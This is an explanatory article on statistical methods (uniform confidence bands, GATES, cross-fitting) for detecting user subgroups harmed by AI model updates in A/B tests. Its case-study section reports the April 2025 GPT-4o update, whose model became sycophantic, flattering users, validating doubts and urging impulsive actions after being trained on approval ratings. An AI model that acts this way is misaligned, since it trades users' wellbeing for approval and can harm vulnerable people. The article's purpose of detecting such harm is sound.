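# Uniform confidence bands for finding users harmed by a model update in randomised deployment tests

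## Randomised tests of a model update, and how an average can hide harm

In a randomised deployment test, or A/B test, a company randomly gives some of a product's users a new version, keeps the rest on the old one, and compares how the two groups fare. Companies that run AI models use these tests before releasing a model update, which here means any change to a deployed model or its instructions that users may notice. An update can be a newly trained model or a single sentence added to the instructions a chatbot receives before every conversation.

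Companies usually judge the result by an average over all test users, which can improve even when some users end up worse off. In *Statistical Performance Guarantee for Subgroup Identification with Generic Machine Learning* (2026), Michael Lingzhi Li and Kosuke Imai of Harvard offer a way to find such users. Their method ranks people by predicted harm and attaches a statistical guarantee to the average effect in whichever top-ranked group the analyst ends up choosing. They illustrate it with simulated data and a prostate cancer trial. No published study seems to have applied it to a model update, so we have to reason about that use from the method's conditions.

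### Treatment effects, averages and groups

Statisticians describe a test by giving each user two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the result the user would have with the updated model, and Y(0) is the result the same user would have with the old one. The outcome might be the number of failed tasks in a week, or a score on a questionnaire about distress. A harm outcome is one coded so that higher is worse. The user's treatment effect is the difference Y(1) − Y(0), and a positive effect therefore means harm. (Li and Imai use the opposite sign, with positive effects as benefits, and note that reversing the ranking and the sign adapts the method to harm.)

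Nobody observes both potential outcomes for one person. A user who spent Monday with the updated model did not also spend that Monday with the old one, so individual effects stay unknown however large the test is. The average effect is easier to estimate because users are assigned to the models at random. The two groups therefore differ only by chance in everything except the model, and the average outcome under the old model can stand in for what the other group would have experienced without the update. The average treatment effect is the mean of Y(1) − Y(0) over all users. The usual estimate is the average outcome in the treated group minus the average in the control group, which *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the difference-in-means estimator.

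This estimate is uncertain because it depends partly on chance, and a confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If the test were repeated many times and a 95% confidence interval computed each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value.

Now suppose that an update lowers the harm outcome by 0.2 points for 95% of users and raises it by 2 points for the other 5%. The average treatment effect is

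0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.05 × 2 = −0.19 + 0.10 = −0.09.

Users are better off by 0.09 points on average, but one user in twenty is worse off by ten times what each of the others gained. Suppose the test has 100,000 users, half on each model, and the harm outcome has a standard deviation of 2 points in both halves. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about −0.115 to −0.065. Because the whole interval is below zero, the company would read it as a clear improvement. A bigger test would not reveal these harmed users, since it would only narrow the interval around −0.09. An update that made every user better off by 0.09 points would have the same average effect.

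To see the harm, the company has to compare similar users on the two models. The conditional average treatment effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x], is the average effect among users who share some characteristics X known before the test. If the harmed 5% in the example were the users who had joined in the past month, the conditional effect for newcomers would be +2. The company could easily detect this large harm if it knew to examine newcomers separately, because comparing about 2,500 of them on each model would give an interval from about 1.9 to 2.1.

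*Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) also uses newcomers in a hypothetical example, where an interface feature makes "power users" more productive but confuses newcomers and drives them away. *Treatment Effect Modification by Latent Classes* (2026) reports effects that differed between kinds of user in a real A/B test of a new recommendation model, with three variants and about 24 million users. Highly engaged users gained significantly under all three variants, but there was limited evidence of any benefit for mostly inactive users or for those who mainly rewatched things. Uneven benefit is a weaker finding than harm, but an average over all users would still have obscured it.

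*Fairness through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques and Sepehri, 2020) looked beyond average effects in thousands of experiments at LinkedIn. It used the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality from economics, to see whether product changes widened or narrowed the gaps between users. Such an index can flag an update for a closer look, but it does not identify the people who lost out. Inequality can also rise without anyone losing, if everybody gains and some gain more.

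### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT‑4o was ChatGPT's default model and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI released an update to the model in late April and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

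The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the update went through automated evaluations, safety checks, hands-on sessions with expert testers, and then a small A/B test. OpenAI judges these tests on aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test users seemed to like the model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that engineers had built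 many candidate versions and put a handful of them into A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of the standout version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. The update had good test results, and OpenAI launched it despite these concerns, which it called "subjective flags". It later said that launching was the wrong decision.

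The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully rolling back to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The first problem with the live test was what it measured. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it said its A/B tests lacked the signals to show how the model was doing on that front. Approval is a poor proxy here because flattered users may approve. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use them again. A search for harmed users would have had the same problem. If OpenAI had applied Li and Imai's method with thumbs-down ratings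 as the harm outcome, it might have found the users who disliked HH but missed those whom the flattery hurt, because subgroup statistics can't make up for a badly chosen outcome.

The average may well have also concealed a harmed minority, but nobody has shown that it did. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports an estimate of the update's effect on any subgroup, and the existing evidence is circumstantial. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases are not confined to the few days when HH was live, and there is no comparison group. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states", while mental health professionals told the Times that the company may be understating the risk. In a separate study of how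 people use chatbots, OpenAI reported that users with a stronger tendency towards attachment in relationships were more likely to experience negative effects. This is a correlation, as the company says, but it suggests that something known about a user beforehand could help predict who is at risk.

Such a group might also be very small. After releasing GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 ChatGPT users. In a test of 100,000 users, the same share would be 70 people, and only half of them would have the updated model.

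A treatment effect measures harm relative to the old model. In the April test, the control group presumably had GG, the late March version that OpenAI later went back to. Altman described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and these included GG. The test could therefore at best have shown how much worse HH was than a model that already flattered its users.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, consider an opt-in trial phase before release and improve its A/B experiments. None of these commitments was to break results down by kind of user. In OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, while still tracking whether people return. It had also begun to measure sycophancy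 in live traffic. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, it reported that sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. This comparison does separate users by group, but only into two groups that were obvious in advance. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

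Some of the pressure to know more about such effects now comes from state governments. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that in June 2026 the states sought records that include how OpenAI keeps users engaged and what it knows about sycophancy. Eight state attorneys general sued in October, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints describe sycophancy as a way to build dependency. No court has tested those allegations yet.

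### Later updates that hurt some users

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and experts whom the Times consulted considered it safer, but it upset a different set of people. Many users complained that it had lost the rapport they had built with GPT-4o, and OpenAI brought the older model back for paying customers, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. When the company set a final retirement date of February 13, 2026, some of those still attached to GPT-4o protested. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had perhaps 100,000 daily users, or 0.1% of the total. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, describes research in which some users of AI companions grieved after a personality update. The same update can therefore reduce harm on one outcome and cause it on another, so a company has to choose the outcome before it asks who is worse off.

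Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints about its coding assistant in spring 2026 to three changes. In March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default before answering. Later that month, a faulty change began discarding the model's earlier reasoning, but only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. In April, a new instruction to keep answers short somewhat reduced coding quality; one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. Each change affected "a different slice of traffic on a different schedule", so together they looked like a vague, inconsistent decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. Anthropic does not describe these releases as randomised tests or estimate the harm to any group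 of users. Still, the idle-session fault resembles the arithmetic example above, because it harmed some users and did not affect the rest.

### What a company needs to know

A company that wants to find the users harmed by an update rarely knows in advance which group to check, and checking many groups raises the risk of a false alarm. If it tests twenty separate groups, none of them harmed, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Li and Imai rank users by a score and compute a confidence band that holds for every top-ranked group at once, with a stated probability in large samples. The company can then choose a group using the same data, and the guarantee still holds.

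That leaves the question of the conditions under which the guarantee holds. Besides some technical requirements, there are three.

- **Random assignment:** chance alone decides which users get the updated model and which keep the old one.
- **No interference:** a user's outcome depends only on the model that this user received, which may not hold where colleagues share a chatbot's work.
- **Random sampling:** the test users are independent draws from the population that the conclusion is about, which is doubtful when a company releases an update first to volunteers or to a single country.

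## Scoring and ranking users by predicted harm

A score is a formula that turns what the company knew about a user before the test into one number. The inputs can include how long the user has had an account, how often they use the product, what they use it for and how they rated past answers. A higher number means more predicted harm from the update. Test users are ranked from highest to lowest score, and the top fraction p is the share p of them with the highest scores.

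The score can use only information from before the test, because random assignment does not balance the two groups on things the update could have changed. Suppose the score included the number of messages each user sent during the test, and the update made people send more. Heavy users of the updated model would then include people who would have been light users of the old one, so high scorers on the two models would no longer be comparable.

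### Predicting the effect or predicting the risk

Li and Imai mention two common kinds of score. An effect score estimates the conditional average treatment effect for users with characteristics x. A baseline risk score estimates how badly these users would do under the old model, E[Y(0) | X = x].

Building an effect score requires outcomes from users of both models. Li and Imai try several algorithms for this. LASSO is a regression that gives each characteristic a weight and sets many of the weights to zero. A causal forest averages many decision trees, which split people into groups that responded differently to the treatment. BART (Bayesian additive regression trees) predicts outcomes by adding up many small trees, and the difference between a user's predicted outcomes under the two models can serve as the score.

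A baseline risk score needs only records from the old model, which a company already has, so every test user remains available for the evaluation. If the harm outcome were distress, this score would rank people who were already likely to be distressed highest. They are a sensible group to check for harm from a flattering chatbot, but the score would probably miss people harmed by something like the idle-session fault in Claude Code, because people who leave a coding session for an hour have no obvious reason to do badly under the old version. An effect score could find them if the records showed who tends to take long breaks and the training data included the fault.

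In one real trial, the two kinds of score would probably have given opposite results. *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied a programme in northern India that used small incentives, text reminders and local ambassadors to encourage vaccination. The paper compared 25 villages that had the full programme with 78 that had none of it. On average, the programme added about 2.8 measles vaccinations per village per month. But in the fifth of villages with the lowest predicted benefit, the programme reduced vaccinations by about 8.0 per village per month (95% interval 2.6 to 13.4).

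Without the programme, the harmed villages would have had about 12.6 vaccinations a month, against 2.4 in the fifth of villages that gained most. A risk score based on low vaccination counts would therefore have ranked the harmed villages near the bottom. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest that the incentives and social pressure may have displaced parents' own motivation, though they do not test this.

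### Keeping the training data separate

The company must either finalise the score before the test or train it on data from people outside the evaluation sample. Otherwise, the same random variation would affect the ranking and make it look more accurate than it is.

Suppose an update affects nobody, and the harm outcome follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points. An algorithm with enough detail to tell every user apart could give high scores to users of the updated model who happened to have a bad week and users of the old model who happened to have a good one. The 10% of users with the highest scores would then appear to be harmed by about 7 points.

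Real algorithms rarely overfit this badly, but they do find patterns in noise. Chernozhukov and colleagues simulated 1,000 people for whom the treatment did nothing, and trained a random forest on half of them. The forest still predicted effects that varied with people's characteristics, but in the other half these predictions had no detectable relation to the true effects.

The company randomly divides the users in a test into two parts, trains the score on one part and then freezes it. It scores and ranks the users in the other part, the evaluation sample, before comparing their outcomes. In the prostate cancer trial, Li and Imai split the patients without using the survival data, trained their scores on 103 of them and evaluated the scores on the remaining 149.

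A company could also train the score on an earlier test or on ordinary usage records. If the earlier update harmed different people, the score remains valid but may poorly predict who is harmed now.

Tied scores also need a rule. A decision tree gives the same score to everyone on the same final branch, and newcomers with almost empty records may also tie. If 3,000 users share the score at the cutoff and the group has room for only 1,000, an analyst could pick the 1,000 with the worst outcomes. Li and Imai prevent this by adding a tiny random number to each score, using a rule set in advance. *Evaluating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Li and Imai, 2026) documents their software, which puts users with exactly equal scores in random order.

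### What a poor score costs

The guarantee concerns the average effect in whatever group the score ranks highest, so it does not depend on the score being accurate. A poor score makes harm harder to find. Take the earlier example, in which an update harms newcomers, who are 5% of users, by 2 points and helps everyone else by 0.2. A perfect score puts the newcomers first, and the average effect in the top 5% is +2. If only half of the top 5% are newcomers, the average is

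0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.9.

If the score ranks users no better than chance, the top 5% resembles the whole user base and its average effect is −0.09. A valid interval is equally likely to contain the true average however good the score is. But once newcomers make up less than about 9% of the top group, that group is better off on average, so there is no average harm to certify. A company that finds no harmed group has therefore learned only that this score did not reveal one.

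Imai and Li tested this with simulations in an earlier paper, *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022, published in a journal in 2025). They drew people from a real dataset with 58 characteristics, generated outcomes from a formula in which effects varied widely, and sorted people into five equal groups by score. LASSO separated people less well than the causal forest. Average effects ran from 3.2 in the lowest group to 5.2 in the highest with LASSO, and from 2.2 to 5.7 with the forest. But the confidence intervals were about equally reliable. Across LASSO, the causal forest and BART, and with evaluation samples of 100 to 2,500, the 95% intervals contained the true group average in 93.6% to 96.4% of simulated trials.

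The cost showed up in how often a statistical test, with a 5% false alarm rate, detected that the five groups had different average effects:

| People used for training | Causal forest, 500 evaluated | Causal forest, 2,500 evaluated | LASSO, 2,500 evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4% | 19.6% | 9.6% |
| 400 | 22.0% | 74.4% | 10.4% |
| 2,000 | 40.4% | 96.0% | 26.2% |

The results also depended on how people were divided between training and evaluation. Training the forest on 400 people and evaluating it on 2,500 worked much better than training on 2,000 and evaluating on 500, although the totals are similar. Training on 100 was worse than either. The best division depends on how hard the harm is to predict, so these proportions won't suit every test.

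### Average effects by score group

A sorted group average treatment effect, or GATES, is the average effect among users grouped by score. Chernozhukov and colleagues define it for separate bins, such as fifths of the ranking. If Gₖ is the set of users in bin k, its GATES is

γₖ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | Gₖ].

Li and Imai use nested top fractions instead, so that the top 40% includes everyone in the top 20%. If S is a user's score and F(S) is the share of users who score no higher, the GATES of the top fraction p is

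Ψ(p) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | F(S) ≥ 1 − p].

With equal bins, each top fraction's effect is the average of the bins inside it. This invented update has the same overall effect as the earlier example, −0.09:

| Bin, from highest scores to lowest | Average effect in the bin | Top fraction ending there | Average effect in the top fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | +1.00 | 20% | +1.00 |
| Second fifth | +0.20 | 40% | +0.60 |
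| Third fifth | −0.30 | 60% | +0.30 |
| Fourth fifth | −0.40 | 80% | +0.125 |
| Last fifth | −0.95 | 100% | −0.09 |

Bins show where in the ranking the harm lies. Top fractions match a decision a company might make, which is to keep the old model for everyone above some score. But they can be misleading if read carelessly. Here, the top 80% is worse off on average, even though two of its four bins are better off.

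To estimate the effect in one of K equal bins, Imai and Li use

τ̂ₖ = (K/n₁) × (sum of outcomes of treated users in the bin) − (K/n₀) × (sum of outcomes of control users in the bin),

where n₁ and n₀ are the total numbers of treated and control users in the evaluation sample. For a top fraction p, Li and Imai's estimator replaces K with 1/p and sums over that fraction.

The formula divides by the number of treated users expected in the bin rather than the number actually there, which can make the estimate much noisier. Suppose 10,000 users are split equally between the models, there are five bins, and the harm outcome averages 50 points. Each bin should have about 1,000 treated and 1,000 control users, but chance could easily make it 1,020 and 980, which alone would shift the estimate by about 2 points. The company can avoid most of this noise by first subtracting a constant from every outcome,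 such as the average outcome in the training data, since the constant cancels out of the treatment effect. Li and Imai's software has an option to centre outcomes for fixed bins, but does not do so automatically for the uniform band.

The variance of the bin estimate is

V(τ̂ₖ) = K² × [E(S²ₖ₁)/n₁ + E(S²ₖ₀)/n₀] − [(K − 1)/(n − 1)] × κₖ².

Here n is the size of the evaluation sample, S²ₖ₁ and S²ₖ₀ are the variances of the outcomes under the updated and old models, with outcomes outside the bin set to zero, and κₖ is the average effect in the bin. The last term arises because the cutoffs come from the sample. Every bin has exactly n/K users, so one user's place in a bin makes another's slightly less likely, which slightly reduces the variance. The 95% interval is τ̂ₖ plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the estimated variance. This interval is pointwise, so it is valid for a bin chosen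 in advance.

Apart from the three main conditions (random assignment, no interference and random sampling), this interval requires that the average effect does not jump at the edge of a bin. Imai and Li prove that even a modest jump can cause a bias that shrinks too slowly for the interval to be reliable. The uniform band requires the average effect to be continuous along the whole ranking. Breaking ties at random does not ensure this, because if a score has only a few values, the average effect can still jump wherever one set of tied users ends and the next begins. Scores with many distinct values are therefore safer.

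### Repeated splits and cross-fitting

Two analysts who split the same data differently may reach different conclusions. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the split many times (250 in the vaccination study), train a new score each time, and report the median estimate and the medians of the intervals' lower and upper ends.

The result describes a typical split. The method works only if the true group effects vary little from split to split compared with the estimation error, which generally requires a large training part. A nominal 95% interval is then guaranteed at least 90% coverage in large samples. Guaranteeing the full 95% takes a further assumption, which Chernozhukov and colleagues checked numerically but could not derive from general conditions. In their simulations, coverage exceeded 95%.

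Imai and Li use cross-fitting, which needs only one round of splitting. They divide the data into, say, five equal folds, train a score on four, and estimate the group effects in the fifth. They repeat this with each fold held out in turn and average the results. Every user's data is used for both training and evaluation, but no user's score depends on their own outcome. The variance formula adds a term for differences between training sets and subtracts one for the precision gained by averaging. The algorithm must also be stable, meaning that the average effect within any range of scores converges quickly as the training data grow.

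In Imai and Li's simulations, the 95% intervals from cross-fitting had coverage between 94.0% and 98.9%, so they were often somewhat wider than necessary. With 2,500 people, cross-fitting detected differences between the causal forest's groups in 51% of trials, compared with 40% for a single split into 2,000 for training and 500 for evaluation. With 500 people in all, however, cross-fitting detected them less often than a single split did.

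Imai and Li (2025), in *Comment on "Generic machine learning inference on heterogeneous treatment effects"*, compared their approach with repeated splitting. Repeated splitting took about 40 times as much computation, and its 95% intervals had nearly 100% coverage. Its intervals were also generally wider than Imai and Li's, although adding a model of baseline outcomes made them about as short in large samples. Imai and Li were evaluating their own method, and they used only LASSO scores in three simulated settings.

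Imai and Li also applied their method to a 1970s US job-training experiment with 722 men, 297 of whom received a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months. The outcome was annual earnings in 1978. With a causal forest and a single split, the estimated gain for the fifth of men with the highest predicted benefit was about $7,200, with an interval from $1,200 to $13,200. With cross-fitting, the estimate was $4,600, with a narrower interval from $1,100 to $8,000.

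The results for the other groups are less reassuring. Under cross-fitting, the fifth with the lowest predicted benefit lost about $3,700 (interval $900 to $6,500), whereas the single split had estimated a gain of $3,400. The second-highest fifth lost $2,600 while the middle fifth gained $5,300, and their intervals do not overlap. This pattern would be unlikely if the ranking were good, but Imai and Li's test of whether average effects rise with the score did not reject the ranking. They describe the test as conservative. With BART, no group had a clear gain or loss. Three algorithms with five groups each produce fifteen pointwise intervals, and an analyst who picks the worst one cannot rely on its 95% coverage.

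### Which score the guarantee covers

Li and Imai's main result applies to the fitted score, meaning the specific formula that training produced. A company usually needs a result of this kind because it would use that formula to decide who keeps the old model. If the company later retrains the score, the new version will rank users differently and need its own evaluation.

A researcher may instead want to know about the population score, the ideal formula that the fitted one approximates. Li and Imai extend the guarantee to it under extra conditions. The training data must again be separate from the evaluation sample, and both scores must have continuous distributions. The largest error in the fitted score, over all possible users, must shrink towards zero as the samples grow. There must also be few users near any cutoff, since a small error in the score can move those users into or out of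 the group. If rₙ bounds the error with an evaluation sample of n users, f(X) is the population score and s is a cutoff, the condition is

√n × maxₛ E[(|Y(1)| + |Y(0)|) × 1{|f(X) − s| ≤ 4rₙ}] → 0.

The term 1{…} is one for users whose scores are within 4rₙ of the cutoff and zero for everyone else. The average effect must also vary continuously with users' rank on the population score.

These conditions are demanding. When scores are spread over a limited range, the share of users near some cutoff is at least roughly proportional to rₙ, so the error has to shrink faster than 1/√n. Even for simple statistical models, the error usually shrinks no faster than one over the square root of the number of training users. The training sample would therefore have to be much larger than the evaluation sample, and flexible algorithms such as causal forests would typically need still more data. A guarantee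 about the fitted score does not require these conditions.

The uniform band also covers only one score and one outcome at a time. If a company tries a causal forest, BART and LASSO on the evaluation sample and reports whichever finds the most harm, the stated coverage no longer applies. The company can safely use the training data to choose a method instead.

The band also does not cover the cross-validated scores that cross-fitting produces. The band's theory requires a single score that is independent of the whole evaluation sample, but five folds produce five formulas, each trained partly on users who are scored with another formula. Li and Imai's software therefore reports only pointwise results for fixed groups when scores are cross-validated. A company that wants to choose the size of the harmed group after seeing the results must keep its training data separate from its evaluation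 data and give up the extra precision of cross-fitting.

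## How the uniform confidence band is built

Once a company has a frozen score and a separate evaluation sample, it can compute the band. Li and Imai have rewritten the derivation since they first published the method in 2023. The version of November 2026 makes six assumptions, starting with the three conditions introduced earlier:

1. Random sampling.
2. No interference.
3. Random assignment, in which exactly n₁ of the n users get the updated model and every set of n₁ users is equally likely. Neither model's share of the users shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.
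4. Scores have a continuous distribution, so exact ties almost never happen.
5. The average effect changes continuously along the ranking, without jumps.
6. The outcomes under both models have finite variance.

The construction does not require normally distributed outcomes or a correct model of how users' characteristics affect them. Any outcome with a minimum and a maximum, such as a questionnaire score from 1 to 7, has finite variance.

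Some testing systems flip a coin for each user, so nobody knows in advance how many will get the updated model. The company can still use the number it observed, n₁, because given that number, every set of n₁ users was equally likely to get the update.

The assumption about jumps is easier to violate. In the earlier example of the harmed newcomers, a perfect score would violate it because the average effect would jump from +2 to −0.2 at the 5% mark. A less accurate score would satisfy it if the share of newcomers declined gradually down the ranking.

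### From outcomes to a curve

The calculation begins by turning each user's outcome into a very rough estimate of that user's treatment effect, called a pseudo-outcome:

ψ̂ᵢ = TᵢYᵢ / (n₁/n) − (1 − Tᵢ)Yᵢ / (n₀/n).

Tᵢ is 1 if user i got the updated model and 0 if they kept the old one, Yᵢ is the outcome the company observed for that user, and n₀ is the number of users on the old model. If half the users are on each model, the pseudo-outcome is 2Yᵢ for a user on the updated model and −2Yᵢ for a user on the old one.

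Suppose a user would fail 5 tasks in a week with the updated model and 3 with the old one. The pseudo-outcome is +10 if the user is randomly assigned the updated model and −6 if assigned the old one. Neither number is close to the true effect of +2, but their average is +2. Pseudo-outcomes are therefore useful for estimating an average effect over many users, but not for judging the effect on one person.

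The analyst then sorts users from highest to lowest score and averages the pseudo-outcomes from the top down. If ψ̂₍ᵢ₎ is the pseudo-outcome of the user in place i, the estimated effect in the top fraction p is

Ψ̂(p) = (1/np) × (ψ̂₍₁₎ + ψ̂₍₂₎ + … + ψ̂₍ₙₚ₎),

with np rounded down in the sum if it is not a whole number. Here is the calculation for eight invented users, four on each model, with failed tasks as the harm outcome:

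| Place in ranking | Model | Failed tasks | Pseudo-outcome | Running total | Estimated effect from the top to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updated | 5 | +10 | 10 | +10.00 |
| 2 | Old | 2 | −4 | 6 | +3.00 |
| 3 | Old | 1 | −2 | 4 | +1.33 |
| 4 | Updated | 4 | +8 | 12 | +3.00 |
| 5 | Updated | 1 | +2 | 14 | +2.80 |
| 6 | Old | 4 | −8 | 6 | +1.00 |
| 7 | Old | 5 | −10 | −4 | −0.57 |
| 8 | Updated | 0 | 0 | −4 | −0.50 |

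The last entry is the ordinary difference in means. Treated users failed 2.5 tasks on average and control users failed 3, so the update looks like an improvement of half a task. In the top half, treated users averaged 4.5 failures and control users 1.5, which gives the +3 in the fourth row.

### Choosing a group after seeing the curve

The top of this curve, +10, comes from one person who had the updated model and failed five tasks, with nobody on the old model to compare them with. Estimates for small groups are the noisiest, so an analyst who looks for harm at the top of a curve will often pick a small group, even when the update harms nobody.

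A pointwise interval does not account for this choice. A one-sided 95% bound is the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors. If the true effect is zero and the analyst fixed the group size in advance, this bound has a 5% chance of wrongly showing harm. Suppose the update affects nobody, the noise is spread evenly down the ranking, and the analyst checks both the top 10% and the whole sample. The chance that at least one bound shows harm is about 9%, a little lower than for two separate groups because the top 10% are also part of the whole sample. If the analyst considers every possible group size, the chance of a false alarm approaches 100% as the sample grows.

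The uniform band avoids this by subtracting a larger amount, C(p), chosen so that the bound holds at all group sizes together:

P(Ψ(p) ≥ Ψ̂(p) − C(p) for every p from 0 to 1) ≥ 1 − α.

For a 95% band, α is 0.05. The probability applies to all values of p at once, so in at least 95% of repeated tests, the whole true curve would lie on or above the band. In those tests, whichever group the analyst picked, its true average effect would be at least as large as its bound.

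People who run computer simulations face a similar problem when they want to know whether the path of a running average looks normal as it settles down. *Brownian Confidence Bands on Monte Carlo Output* explains that the confidence interval for the final estimate is not enough to determine a region for the whole path. It approximates the path with a random process called Brownian motion. Li and Imai take a similar approach, but their path runs down a ranking of users.

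### Where the error in the curve comes from

To find C(p), we need to know how far the estimated curve is likely to stray from the true one. This is easier to work out for running totals than for averages. Let A(p) = pΨ(p), which is the average effect in the top fraction multiplied by its size, and let Â(p) = pΨ̂(p) be its estimate. Li and Imai prove that in large samples √n × (Â(p) − A(p)) behaves like the random curve

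G(p) = W(r(p)) + ∫₀ᵖ [λ(u) − λ(p)] dB(u) − d(p)N.

In this formula, λ(u) is the average effect among users at rank u, where 0 is the top of the ranking and 1 is the bottom. W is a Wiener process (Brownian motion), B is a Brownian bridge and N is a standard normal variable. The functions r and d depend on the outcomes.

Each pseudo-outcome differs from the average effect at that user's rank, partly because people's outcomes vary and partly because the test assigned models at random. As the analyst adds users one at a time down the ranking, these differences accumulate like the steps of a random walk. With very many tiny steps, a random walk becomes a Wiener process, which starts at zero, moves independently over separate stretches of time, and has variance t at time t.

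r(p) is the variance accumulated over the top fraction p of users. It rises faster where users' pseudo-outcomes are noisier. In the earlier test of 100,000 users, the harm outcome had a standard deviation of 2 points. If outcomes are centred on zero, pseudo-outcomes have a standard deviation of about 4, so r(p) is about 16p. For the whole sample (p = 1), this gives a standard error of √(16/100,000), or about 0.013 points.

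Some error comes from who is placed in the group, because the top 10% of the sample are not exactly the people who would be in the top 10% of the population. In a sample of 1,000, we expect 100 users to score above the population's cutoff, but the actual number typically differs by 9 or 10. If 110 users score above the cutoff, the sample's top 100 leaves out the lowest ten of them.

The term with B represents the resulting error. B is a Brownian bridge, which is a Wiener process pinned to zero at both ends. B(p) is the surplus or shortage of sample users above the population's cutoff, rescaled for sample size. It is zero at both ends because none of the sample is in the top 0% and all of it is in the top 100%. The integral splits into ∫₀ᵖ λ(u) dB(u), which adds up the effect of having too many or too few users at each rank, and −λ(p)B(p), which accounts for moving the cutoff until the group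 has the right size.

If the average effect is the same at every rank, these two pieces cancel and the whole term vanishes. Swapping some users for others then makes no difference to the average. Even when effects vary, the term can be small. Suppose the average effect falls steadily from +0.91 at the top of the ranking to −1.09 at the bottom, in a test with the same noise as before. Errors in who belongs to the group then account for about 1% of the variance for the top half and about 2% for the whole sample. (The whole sample has no cutoff, but it can still contain too many users from one end of the ranking.)

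The Wiener process needs a correction because Li and Imai assume a test in which exactly n₁ users get the update. If too many of those users happen to be near the top of the ranking, there must be too few further down, so some of the noise cancels out. The Wiener process would be right without the correction if the company had flipped a separate coin for each user, so that the number of treated users could vary.

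N stands for the surplus of treated users that coin flips would have produced, in standard deviations, and d(p) is how much each standard deviation would move the running total. Subtracting d(p)N removes this variation. If π is the share of users on the updated model, and μ₁(p) and μ₀(p) are the running totals of average outcomes under the updated and old models, then

d(p) = [(1 − π)μ₁(p) + πμ₀(p)] / √(π(1 − π)).

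In a simple case from Li and Imai, half the users are on each model, and every user's outcome is exactly one half whichever model they get. The effect is zero and outcomes don't vary, so the only uncertainty is how many of the top-ranked users were treated. Without the correction, the error would be W(p), which is most spread out at p = 1. The actual error is W(p) − pW(1), a Brownian bridge, which is zero at p = 1 because the total number of treated users is known.

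The outcomes still need to be centred when the correction is used. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 in the earlier example of 10,000 users with an average outcome of 50. For the whole sample, the correction removes all the extra noise, so the standard error is 0.04 with or without centring. For the top half, the number of treated users can still vary, so the standard error is about 1.0 without centring and about 0.06 with it.

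Without the correction, the band would still be safe but could be wider than necessary. Li and Imai's argument for this relies on a result about normally distributed random vectors centred on zero, which Fogarty (2026) proved in *Gaussian comparison above the median*. If a closed convex region contains the more variable of two such vectors at least half the time, the less variable one is at least as likely to be inside it. The errors that stay below a boundary at every group size form such a region, and removing d(p)N makes the error less variable. A boundary that works without the correction therefore also works with it, so the correction cannot increase the smallest possible area. The corrected band could still be wider at some group sizes, because the two calculations may produce boundaries of different shapes.

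### The shape of the boundary

The band needs a boundary that the random curve G will stay below 95% of the time, and many boundaries would do. Li and Imai consider boundaries of the form

β₀√v(1) + β₁√v(p).

They call β₀ the intercept and β₁ the slope. The function v(p) is another running total of variance. It measures pseudo-outcomes against the overall average effect c instead of the average effect at each rank:

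v(p) = r(p) + ∫₀ᵖ [λ(u) − c]² du.

The analyst can estimate v(p) by adding up (ψ̂₍ᵢ₎ − ĉ)² over the top fraction p and dividing by n, where ĉ is the estimated overall effect. This gives the boundary more room where more noise has accumulated. The band's validity doesn't depend on v being the exact variance of the error, because the analyst simulates the error separately to set β₀ and β₁.

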